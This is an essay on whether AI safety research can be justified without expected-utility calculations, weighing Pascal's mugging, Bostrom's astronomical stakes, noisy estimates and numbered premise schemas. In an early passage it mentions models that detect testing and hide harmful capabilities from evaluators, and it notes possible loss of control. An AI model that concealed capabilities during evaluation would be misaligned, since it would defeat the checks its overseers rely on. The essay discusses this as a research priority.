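# Whether AI safety research is justified without expected-utility estimates

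## What does it mean to justify AI safety research without expected-utility estimates?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes work on making these systems pursue the goals people intend for them and detecting when they do not. Some of its defenders justify it with an expected-utility estimate. They multiply the chance that the research prevents a disaster by the value of preventing it, then compare the product with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Others think the research is justified without such an estimate because very capable AI is possible, people can build it, it would be dangerous, and a danger of this kind calls for research.

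*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts technical AI safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that meet a specification, monitoring and controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. One priority, for example, is to develop evaluations that still work on a model that can tell when it is being tested, because such a model may show fewer harmful capabilities than it has.

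The harms at issue vary widely in size. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises an expert assessment that lists malicious use, malfunctions (including a possible loss of control) and systemic effects such as labour market disruption. Only some of these could amount to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Such a loss of control includes a world where people survive but no longer decide anything important and cannot regain that power. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses the term "permanent disempowerment" and counts extinction as one form of it.

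Arguments about existential catastrophe mostly concern AI systems more capable than any built so far. Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is advanced AI that greatly exceeds human ability across those tasks. Casper and Mindermann instead call advanced AI "artificial general intelligence" and reserve "artificial superintelligence" for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level.

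### Expected utility

Expected utility puts a value on an act whose outcome is uncertain. One lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a utility (a number for how good or bad it is), multiplies the two, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of act A, the p's are their probabilities and u is the utility of each. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose means to one's ends.

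A homeowner's $200,000 house has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year. Full insurance costs $600, which is more than her expected loss of $400. But the dollar amounts greatly understate how much she would mind losing the house. Suppose she assigns a utility of 100 to a year with no fire and no premium, 0 to losing the house uninsured, and 99.9 to paying the premium, whether or not there is a fire, since the insurer would pay for rebuilding. Going without insurance then has an expected utility of 0.998 × 100 + 0.002 × 0 = 99.8, which is less than 99.9, so she should insure. If the chance of fire were 1 in 2,000, going without would have an expected utility of 99.95, so she should not insure. The two options are equal at 1 in 1,000, and she can't use this calculation to decide until she settles on a probability.

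Other rules ask for less. Maximin, the rule of picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probability at all. Her worst case with insurance is 99.9 and her worst case without it is 0, so she insures. (She would also insure at the same price against a fire with a chance of one in a billion, which is the usual complaint about maximin.)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she never calculates anything. The axioms include being able to rank any two options, and ranking A above C if she ranks A above B and B above C. A homeowner who buys insurance because her father always did may fit a set of utilities that somebody else works out afterwards. Being able to write down such numbers therefore does not show that an argument rests on them. The test must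 be whether the conclusion would fail without the numbers, or without the rule of maximising expected utility.

### Three senses of "without"

Justifying AI safety research without expected-utility estimates can have a weak, middle or strong sense, depending on what the justification leaves out.

In the weak sense, justifying AI safety research without expected-utility estimates means leaving out the vast value of the long-term future. An advocate might argue that eight billion people are alive today, so research that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 of them in expectation, and that this is worth a good deal of money.

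In the middle sense, a person justifies the research without numerical estimates of expected value. She might argue that nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, but the chance is not negligible, the loss would be enormous, and the research is cheap by comparison, so someone should do it.

In the strong sense, the justification does not rely on the rule of maximising expected utility. Someone might argue that people who build something that could kill others owe it to those others to find out how to make it safe, whatever a cost-benefit calculation would show.

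Despite what the labels suggest, an argument that passes the strong test does not necessarily pass the other two. The argument about 80,000 lives passes the weak test but fails the middle one, because it is a numerical estimate. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* makes a similar argument. The journalist Dylan Matthews had objected that anyone who wants to reduce existential risk must be able to tell one astronomically small chance of success from another, which nobody can do. The paper replies that this objection would succeed only if Matthews had shown the chance of doing useful safety research to be below one in a hundred. With a chance of around one in a hundred, the argument does not need an enormous future to make up for a tiny probability, but it still depends on an estimate of the probability.

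An argument can also rely on the expected-utility rule without giving any figures. One participant in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI, wrote that nobody can guarantee that the deadline is far off, and so "expected utility calculation says we must still work as fast as possible". The comment passes the middle test because it contains no number, but fails the strong test because it explicitly appeals to the rule. Passing the middle test may mean little here, since the participant invoked a calculation without carrying it out.

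A decision can also depend entirely on expected-utility estimates without maximising expected utility in the ordinary way. Suppose the homeowner knows only that her risk of fire lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. Under Γ-maximin, a decision rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the rivals to expected utility, she would work out the expected utility of each act at every probability in that range and compare the lowest results. The lowest is 99.5 without insurance and 99.9 with it, so she insures. A case for safety research that used this rule would pass the strong test and fail the middle one. It would also fail the weak test if it had to count trillions of unborn people to make extinction bad enough.

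### Three conclusions

Arguments for AI safety research also differ in their conclusions. One may conclude that some of this research is justified, that more of it is justified than people now do, or that it should come before other causes. The first conclusion is modest, because it requires only that the first few researchers be worth their salaries. Showing that there should be more research requires some account of how much there is already and what the next researcher would add. Putting it before other causes requires comparing it with everything else the money could buy, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some common measure of value.

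Casper and Mindermann argue, without estimating expected utility, that public and private funding for AI safety has to grow faster because investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace work on safety and current science does not adequately cover some severe risks. The gap in spending does not by itself prove a shortage. Builders spend far more on houses than towns spend on fire brigades, but that doesn't show that the brigades are too small. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about severe risks. Casper and Mindermann also concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, which is more a reason to give developers better incentives than to do further research.

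People who claim that safety research should take priority over other causes usually use the vast-stakes argument, which holds that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs other goods because the future could hold an enormous number of lives. *Summary*, Harris's digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the position that making extinction slightly less likely would be by far the best use of limited resources, ahead of work on poverty, inequality, global health or racial injustice. Thorstad argues against this position, and others compare such reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an expected-utility maximiser gives in to an absurd promise because the payoff is large enough. Someone who agrees with these critics can still believe that the world does too little safety research, since there may be other arguments for that belief.

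### How the question arose

The 2010 LessWrong discussion began with a post about one charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He later came to see superintelligence as a threat, and the institute began working on how to make it safe. It relied on donations, and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

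Alexander Kruel (2010), posting as XiXiDu, asked in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* what evidence supported the institute's premises. In the January 2011 version of the post, he complained that most of the arguments came down to "a few propositions and the use of probability and utility calculations" to justify action. He could not judge estimates nested inside other estimates, and even if someone told him the figures, he wanted to know what data supported them. He saw a framework in which each estimate supported the next, with no peer review or outside examination, and called it a castle in the air. He called superhuman AI a valid speculation but denied that anyone could found a movement on it. In the comments, he wrote that if someone told him a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would ask where the 75% came from.

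Yudkowsky replied in the same thread and referred Kruel to earlier writings for the factual claims, chiefly his debate with the economist Robin Hanson on how fast an AI could improve itself. He argued that Kruel should handle any remaining doubt by discounting the expected utility of a donation by the probability that the claims were true, and then give everything to whichever cause offered the most expected utility per dollar. In his view, donors should split their money among causes only if they had so much that the returns began to fall. He said the probability estimate should account for the difficulty of judging a question, and that suspending judgment was "not a realistic policy".

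This reply has considerable merit. A donor who waits for certainty is also making a choice, and under expected utility theory, doubt about a premise only lowers an estimate. But the reply assumes that every doubt can be expressed as a single number, which is one of the theory's most disputable assumptions. The standard illustration, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first puts it below one third and the second puts it above. Yudkowsky regarded this dislike of unknown odds as a source of inconsistent behaviour, but some decision theorists consider it a reasonable response to thin evidence, which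 was what Kruel was complaining about.

Kruel responded by asking for the calculation: "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" That seems fair, since anyone who justifies an act by a calculation invites others to check its inputs. Readers of the blog of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, had a similar exchange the same month. Paul Crowley wrote that a donor need not be confident that a gift will reduce the risk, so long as the expected reduction is more than negligible. Another reader, Jonah S., agreed in principle but replied that in practice one has to be especially vigilant about whether an organisation makes a positive difference at all.

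Kruel was himself a donor to the institute, according to the LessWrong thread. He did not dispute that some of this work deserved support, but asked why it should get most of his money. Yudkowsky replied by arguing that the work should have priority over other causes, and advised backing the single best cause.

Kruel had made two complaints, one about utility calculations and one about evidence, and an argument that drops the calculations addresses only the first. Its factual premises still need support. Kruel later drew up his own list of premises in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, but the argument in its simplest form has three. The possibility premise is that logic and physics don't rule out advanced AI. The feasibility premise is that people could build it with attainable resources, within a period that matters to present decisions. The danger premise is that advanced AI, once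 built, could cause catastrophe unless someone acts to prevent it. Because facts alone don't yield a recommendation, the argument also needs a normative premise, the bridging principle: if a technology may be catastrophic in this way, we should research how to prevent the catastrophe.

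## Why look for a case that does not rest on expected utility?

If the right choice is the one that maximises expected utility, a favourable calculation is enough to justify safety research. The best-known such calculation is the vast-stakes argument. Someone who trusts that argument has little need for another, so the reasons to look for one are mostly reasons to distrust the vast-stakes argument.

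### The vast-stakes argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its classic form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, or 10²³ people at any one time. The number is far larger if future people could be computer simulations. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could get 10⁴² operations per second out of a star and its planets, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and all the stars together could run 10³⁸. Each century without settlement would lose about that many lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. He added that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

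Even on the smaller estimate, settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives. But Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put all their effort into reducing existential risk rather than speeding up settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hardly change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so taking one percentage point off the risk that humanity never gets there is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

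A worked example shows how little the research has to achieve. Take the smaller figure of 10²³ people at a time, and suppose that each lives for a century and that the settlements last a billion years. That is 10 million centuries with 10²³ lives in each, or 10³⁰ lives. Suppose also that some piece of research lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion:

10³⁰ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10¹²

The research saves a trillion lives in expectation, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. If a surviving humanity had only a 1 in 100 chance of ever settling the stars, the research would save 10 billion lives in expectation, still more than everyone on Earth.

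Bostrom calculates that even if a glorious future has only a 1% chance of coming about, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present lives. The calculation appears in a *New Yorker* profile, which a reader quoted in the comments on Wiblin's *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (2015). It assumes a future with about 10⁴² lives, which would take a million years at a rate of 10³⁸ simulated lives per century.

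Besides the astronomy, the argument relies on the moral assumptions that a happy life that never begins is a loss, and that one person's welfare doesn't matter less because many others are happy. Bostrom considered what would follow if only people who already exist, or will exist anyway, could be harmed. Each living person would then lose about 40 years on average from sudden extinction. He thought this put extinction in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and that a donor would need detailed calculations to choose between them. But if some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the settled universe, the stakes become astronomical again, and this time they favour speed, because those people must first be kept from dying of old age. The same method can therefore support either caution or haste, depending on whose lives are counted.

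### Pascal's mugging

Many people feel that an argument has gone wrong if its conclusion stays the same for almost any chance of success. Yudkowsky (2007) turned this feeling into a puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and the fourth arrow makes the stranger's number far larger than that.

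A bigger threat is presumably less believable, but its probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger number of victims. Yudkowsky considered Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for assigning probabilities before any evidence comes in, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. Adding an arrow takes only a few bits, so it might divide the probability by ten or a hundred, while it turns 7.6 trillion into a number nobody could write out in full. However sceptical the victim is at the start, the mugger can add arrows until the probability multiplied by the number of victims is as large as he likes. Yudkowsky had no solution. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and he worried about an AI that lacked the instinct to refuse.

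*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with smaller numbers and a more careful victim. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay the mathematician Blaise Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal replies that the more money the man promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he made, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because he has given the same probability for promises of every size, the mugger can make an offer large enough to outweigh it. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal gives up his wallet.

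The vast-stakes argument involves no magic, but it relies on the same multiplication, and people could use that to argue for other causes. A campaigner could say that the wrong political system would trap humanity on Earth for ever, and claim that the same 10³⁰ lives depend on opposing it. A cult could make a similar claim. Defenders of expected utility answer that these causes have different probabilities and compete for the same money, so the calculation would favour only the best of them. That is correct, but someone still has to judge whether one cause's chance is 10⁻¹⁵ and another's only 10⁻¹⁸, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle that.

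Some philosophers try to justify refusing the mugger without giving up expected utility. Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" reply is that we can ignore a tiny chance of a great reward if choosing differently might bring many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. For all Pascal knows, another wizard will reward him for keeping his wallet. This reply works when there is no more reason to expect the reward from one choice than from the other. It would defeat the case for AI safety research only if the research were about as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, and critics of the research would have to argue that it is.

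Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, rejects the rule instead. He would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities attached to them, and calculate with the rest. The difficulty is where to set the threshold, and the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* collects some proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet, his contemporary, chose one in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion and allows people to differ within reason. Pascal can then ignore the mugger's promise and keep his wallet, although the probability that the mugger has magic powers at all, which Pascal puts at one in a quadrillion, would be just high enough to count. Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of one percent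 is far below the threshold.

However, the proposal has problems beyond the choice of threshold. Whether a probability is small depends on how finely one describes the event. The interview mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in 10 risk of existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years. Spread evenly over the century, that is about one in 9 million per hour, which is well below Condorcet's threshold. Anyone who ignored the risk in each hour would ignore it altogether. Monton's threshold is much lower, but the risk also falls below it if the century is divided into intervals of about 16 millionths of a second.

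A similar difficulty arises with lotteries. Suppose that a lottery has 100,000 tickets and that every ticket wins a different valuable prize. Under Buffon's rule each prize is too unlikely to count, so a free ticket is worth nothing, although its holder is certain to win something. Cibinel, in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), argues from lotteries of this general kind that a person who ignores small probabilities needs a way to tell the harmless cases from the troublesome ones, and that one way of doing so lets the mugger's reasoning back in. ("Nicolausian" refers to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested ignoring small probabilities in 1714.)

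More elaborate versions avoid some of these results but lead to other problems. One version ranks all the outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the unlikely extremes at each end. This handles the hours and the lottery, but a person who follows it can be led through a series of trades in which she pays for something she could have kept for free. Another version ignores any situation that is very unlikely to arise, including one in which a person's own effort makes the difference. An example from the interview is an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, they will probably succeed. But under this rule each operator ignores the tiny chance that his own shot will make the difference, so nobody fires.

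The asteroid case matters for safety research because one researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe is presumably small too. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* treats each person's small chance as the strongest objection from small probabilities to work on existential risk. It replies that any rule that gives the right answer in the asteroid case must consider what people can do together, and together they have more than a negligible chance. I see no easy way for a critic to reject this reply and still support defending the planet against asteroids.

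Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* separates two reasons for treating a small probability as zero. The number may be a real chance, like the odds printed on a lottery ticket, or it may only express somebody's uncertainty about how the world works. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion only expresses his uncertainty. He has no data on how often muggers keep such promises, and he would have been just as comfortable saying one in 10 quintillion, which would have made the offer a bad one. So perhaps the lack of evidence for the number matters more than how small it is.

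### Noisy estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky used this lack of evidence to object to multiplying several rough guesses and taking the answer at face value. Suppose he can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that giving the same $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Taking that guess literally would mean letting the child drown. He also thought that people who trusted such figures would see no reason to pay for checking them, even though a cause that looks far better than all others on little evidence is the one that most needs checking.

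His remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one believed before seeing the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate does this when it ranks beers, by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three real reviews of five stars then scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher, as most drinkers would expect, because there is more evidence that it is good.

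Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used a model in which both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for him.) Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is e. The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around the middle. The adjusted value is an average of m and x, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

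adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this reduces to x/(e² + 1). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 gives 10/2, or 5. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives 10/101, or about 0.1. If someone claims a hundred times as much on equally weak grounds, the estimate and the error are both 1,000, and the adjusted value is 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001. That is about a hundredth of the adjusted value of the smaller claim, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

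This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in step with the estimate. If the error stays at 10 while the estimate rises to 1,000, the adjusted value rises to 9.9. The assumption is reasonable for a mugger who can name any number, and for the vast-stakes argument to the extent that its figures are equally unconstrained. It is less reasonable for an estimate whose parts each have some evidence behind them.

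The other assumption is that the prior follows a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. An act ten standard deviations better than average has a prior probability of about one in 10²³. Anyone who thinks eradicating smallpox did thousands of times more good than an ordinary charity of the same cost will want a prior that makes such results more likely. Karnofsky noted that one can apply the same formula to logarithms, so that each step on the scale means ten times as much good. Suppose the prior is centered on the typical charity, at 0, with a standard deviation of one step, and someone claims to do a million times as much good as that charity (six steps), with an error of three steps. The formula gives 6/10, or 0.6 of a step, which is about four times as much good as the typical charity. A claim of a trillion times, with the same error, comes out at about 16 times, so the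 adjustment is still drastic, but the larger claim now counts for more.

Karnofsky admitted that the choice of prior is hard to justify. For a charity that treats intestinal worms, he could not say whether to compare it with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind. The choice is harder still for AI safety research, which one might compare with scientific research in general, past efforts to make machines safe, or past warnings about the end of the world. He did not reject the aim of doing the most good in expectation, but he thought people with this aim should rely on judgement and many kinds of evidence, since they can seldom make the adjustment properly with a formula. His argument gives good reason to distrust the trillion lives in the worked example, but it doesn't show that safety research does little good.

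### Unreliable probabilities

Karnofsky's method requires an estimate of how far to trust its other estimates. Some people doubt that it makes sense to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at all. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) calls the concept of a "probability of doom" "badly misleading". He argues that some choices would make disaster almost inevitable and others would make it very unlikely, so a single figure hides what matters most, which is what people choose to do. Nielsen had heard people at AI companies quote their figures fatalistically, as if they had no part in the outcome. He thinks the figures serve mainly as marketing, since a high or low figure from a well-known person makes others wonder why they chose it.

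An expected-utility calculation can answer part of this complaint. It uses the probability of catastrophe with the research and without it, rather than a single probability of doom, and the difference between the two is the effect of the research. Doctors make the same comparison when they tell a patient the chance of surviving with and without an operation. They can base their figures on records of earlier patients, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence.

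Nielsen also describes how little the evidence constrains people's opinions. Physicists once found it hard to believe that moving clocks slow down, but they soon agreed because experiments showed it. Experts on AI still disagree enormously about whether it threatens human existence in the coming decades. Nielsen sees few of them change their minds about anything large, and he suspects that their friends influence them more than the arguments do. He doesn't blame them, because he thinks the arguments on both sides are weak and the problem is extremely hard. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, the difference may come from their temperaments.

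Surveys of experts offer some help, though less than their precise medians suggest. Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* cited a median researcher who in 2015 gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050. A reader objected that earlier predictions of this kind had been wildly wrong. The reply was that such forecasts are unreliable but there is not much better to go on, and that a fair reading of the surveys allowed for anything from the current decade to a few centuries. A range that wide is compatible with either urgent concern or very little concern. The forecasts also cover only when the technology will arrive, not the chance that it would be disastrous or the chance that research would help.

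Nielsen still considers the risk large enough to take very seriously, though he says he has no strong feelings about its size beyond that. This is a judgement about probability, but it is too coarse to use in Bostrom's multiplication.

### Were the probabilities ever tiny?

The objections so far have the most force against someone who admits that the research will almost certainly achieve nothing and appeals to the size of the future to make up for it. Many people who favour the research say that they never argued like this. Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good, complained that critics were using Pascal's mugging to avoid the actual argument. Wiblin offered the following set of beliefs as an example of what a supporter might think:

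- There is a 10% chance that humanity creates superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable researchers who spend their careers on it would add a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points, to the chance of a solution.

Multiplying 10% by 0.3 percentage points gives the team a 0.03% chance of making such an AI significantly safer, or about one in 3,300. Each member's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. Wiblin checked the third belief against the size of the field, which was small enough at the time that five more people would have enlarged it by a fifth. He compared these odds with the chance that one more scientist brings forward a cure for malaria, or that one more health worker stops an Ebola outbreak from spreading, since people take such jobs without appealing to trillions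 of unborn lives.

Wiblin's figures also show what is wrong with a strict cutoff for small probabilities. Under Buffon's rule, the team's one-in-3,300 chance is large enough to count, but each member's one-in-17,000 chance is not. The rule therefore implies that the team should go ahead but that none of its members should take part.

The figures are only illustrative, and Wiblin said it was quite reasonable to find them too optimistic. But they could be much lower without being Pascalian. Suppose the chance of superintelligence is 1%, and the team adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of a solution. The team's chance of success is then one in a million, and each member's is one in five million. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" points out that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. In an earlier piece, which Carey quotes,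 Wiblin put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, and noted that nobody tells volunteers to go home because they are victims of Pascal's mugging.

The election comparison shows that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth acting on, but it can't show that safety research has such a chance. Elections happen on known dates, with counted votes and past margins, and a volunteer knows which result her work favours. In safety research the equivalents of all these are in dispute, and Wiblin himself allowed that there are strong arguments for waiting, or for doubting whether present work does more good than harm.

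At a 2015 conference on effective altruism, people told Dylan Matthews that reducing AI risk was enormously important however small the chance of success. He objected that such tiny chances are hard to tell apart. Carey thought Matthews had given reasons for uncertainty but treated them as reasons to expect near-certain failure. Carey argued that someone who doesn't know whether AI can be built, or whether it would dominate humans, should guess a probability closer to 50% than to zero.

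This is a fair reply to anyone who treats ignorance as disproof, but it proves less than Carey wanted. The argument for the research requires several claims to be true together. Four independent claims with a probability of 50% each have a joint probability of about 6%, and the last claim, that a donation would change the outcome, can't plausibly have a probability near 50%. A reader of Carey's piece made a similar point, saying that nobody would think a $1,000 donation had a 25% chance of saving the world, and that once one admits the chance is much lower, it isn't obvious how low the estimate should be. Another reader asked for evidence that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, that this would be bad, and that anyone could change the result. The person who replied was confident about the first claim and called the third harder. They listed donations, meetings with governments,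 a popular book and some theoretical results, but conceded that none of them yet showed how to make AI friendly.

The charge of Pascalian reasoning had some basis, since Matthews had heard people reason that way. One of Wiblin's readers said the same of most arguments he had heard for work on existential risk. But Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, rejects that reasoning. He has said that people worried about existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts, for two reasons. He believes that some ways of reducing the risk have at least a middling chance of working, and that these would beat any long shot competing for the same money. He also thinks it is bad reasoning to say that the probability of success can be arbitrarily small, because then no evidence could change the conclusion. Someone who reasoned this way would carry on as before even if new evidence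 made success a million times less likely.

Wiblin's reply therefore answers the mugging objection by making the case for safety research depend on the facts again. The argument does not need 10³⁰ future lives, because even one chance in five million of saving the eight billion people now alive is worth 1,600 lives in expectation. Like the earlier argument about 80,000 lives, it passes the weak test but fails the middle one, because somebody still has to estimate roughly how likely superintelligence is, how likely work on the problem is to succeed, and how much a few more people would add. Everything Karnofsky and Nielsen say about weak evidence applies to these rough probabilities. But an error of ten or a hundred times need not change the decision, whereas nobody could tell how large the error in Bostrom's calculation might be.

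Wiblin ended with an argument that requires even fewer assumptions. The safety problem may turn out to be a misunderstanding, fairly easy, or almost impossible, or it may be a close call that depends on how hard people work and how soon they start. He thought too little focused work had been done to tell which, and that this uncertainty was no reason to assume one of the first three, in which more work would make no difference. He gave no probability for the close call, and his argument only requires the reader to agree that it is too likely to ignore.

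## What are the premises, and how do they lead to the conclusion?

Wiblin's last argument uses hardly any numbers, but it still assumes that people may build superintelligence and may find it hard to make safe. Several writers have set out assumptions like these as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which one they reject. Kruel did this to attack the argument, while MIRI and the philosopher Richard Chappell did it to defend it. Three other philosophers used a two-premise version to ask how humanity might survive.

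### The written versions

Kruel's list is the longest. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he gave nine premises that must all be true for the Singularity Institute to be worth a donor's money. Five of them describe an intelligence explosion, in which an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and soon leaves humans far behind:

- P1: Fast, and therefore dangerous, self-improvement is logically possible.
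- P2: It is physically possible.
- P3: It is economically feasible.
- P4: It is what happens by default once people create an AI with general intelligence.
- P5: People will develop such an AI quickly.

The other four concern the charity:

- P6: The institute can solve the problem of making AI friendly.
- P7: Its work does not increase the risks from AI.
- P8: Its work does not cause some further harm, such as an almost-friendly AI that keeps people alive in misery.
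- P9: It makes sense to support the institute now.

Kruel also attached a condition to P1, that running a simple algorithm very fast is enough to outwit humanity, and another to P3, that the AI can get the resources it needs. He doubted both conditions. He wrote that if 100 leading scientists and strategists travelled back to ancient Rome with machine guns, they would run out of ammunition before they could conquer it, because they could not make more without modern industry.

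Under P6, Kruel compared expected utilities. Suppose that unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger has a 10% chance. If the AI problem is at most a sixth as likely to be solvable as the other, a donor does at least as well by funding work on the other danger. Kruel needed this comparison because he was asking which charity does the most good.

MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) contains the institute's own premises:

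1. Humans have a general ability to solve problems and achieve goals in many different fields.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
3. If people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future.
4. Such systems will not be beneficial by default.

The post pairs each claim with at least one opposing view. Its author was least certain of the third claim because it depends on whether an AI system could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over humanity. The author still expected that one could.

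Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, wrote for fellow philosophers who confidently dismiss the risk. He could not tell whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought that people should ignore it anyway. His premises are roughly these:

1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time. Nothing rules it out in principle, and politics won't necessarily stop it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
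2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a credible concern that humanity will gradually lose power.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction, which warrant urgent investigation and precautions. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

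He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. He doesn't specify what form these should take, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

The shortest version of the argument, from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that either premise is certain, and they describe ways each could fail, which they call survival stories. AI might never become powerful enough, because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. Or humanity might survive powerful AI, because the AI's goals prevent it from destroying us or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

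### One schema

All four versions contain some form of the possibility, feasibility and danger premises, although they divide the claims differently and reach different conclusions.

| | *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* | MIRI | Chappell | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | P1 and P2 | Machines could far exceed human intelligence | Nothing rules out superintelligence in principle | Part of "AI will become extremely powerful" |
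| Feasible | P3 | Human-level AI is likely within a century | At least a 1% chance within five years | AI will become extremely powerful |
| Dangerous | P4 and P5 | AI will shape the future and won't be beneficial by default | We can't be confident of surviving it | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity |
| Bridging principle | Give where the money does the most good | Prioritise research into whatever has most influence on the future | Don't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment | None |
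| Conclusion | The institute is the best charity (which Kruel denies) | AI is important | Investigate and take precautions | AI threatens humanity's existence |

Let P, F and D stand for the possibility, feasibility and danger premises, and let R stand for the claim that people should research how to prevent the catastrophe. The argument is then:

P, F and D are true.
If P, F and D are true, then R is true.
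Therefore, R is true.

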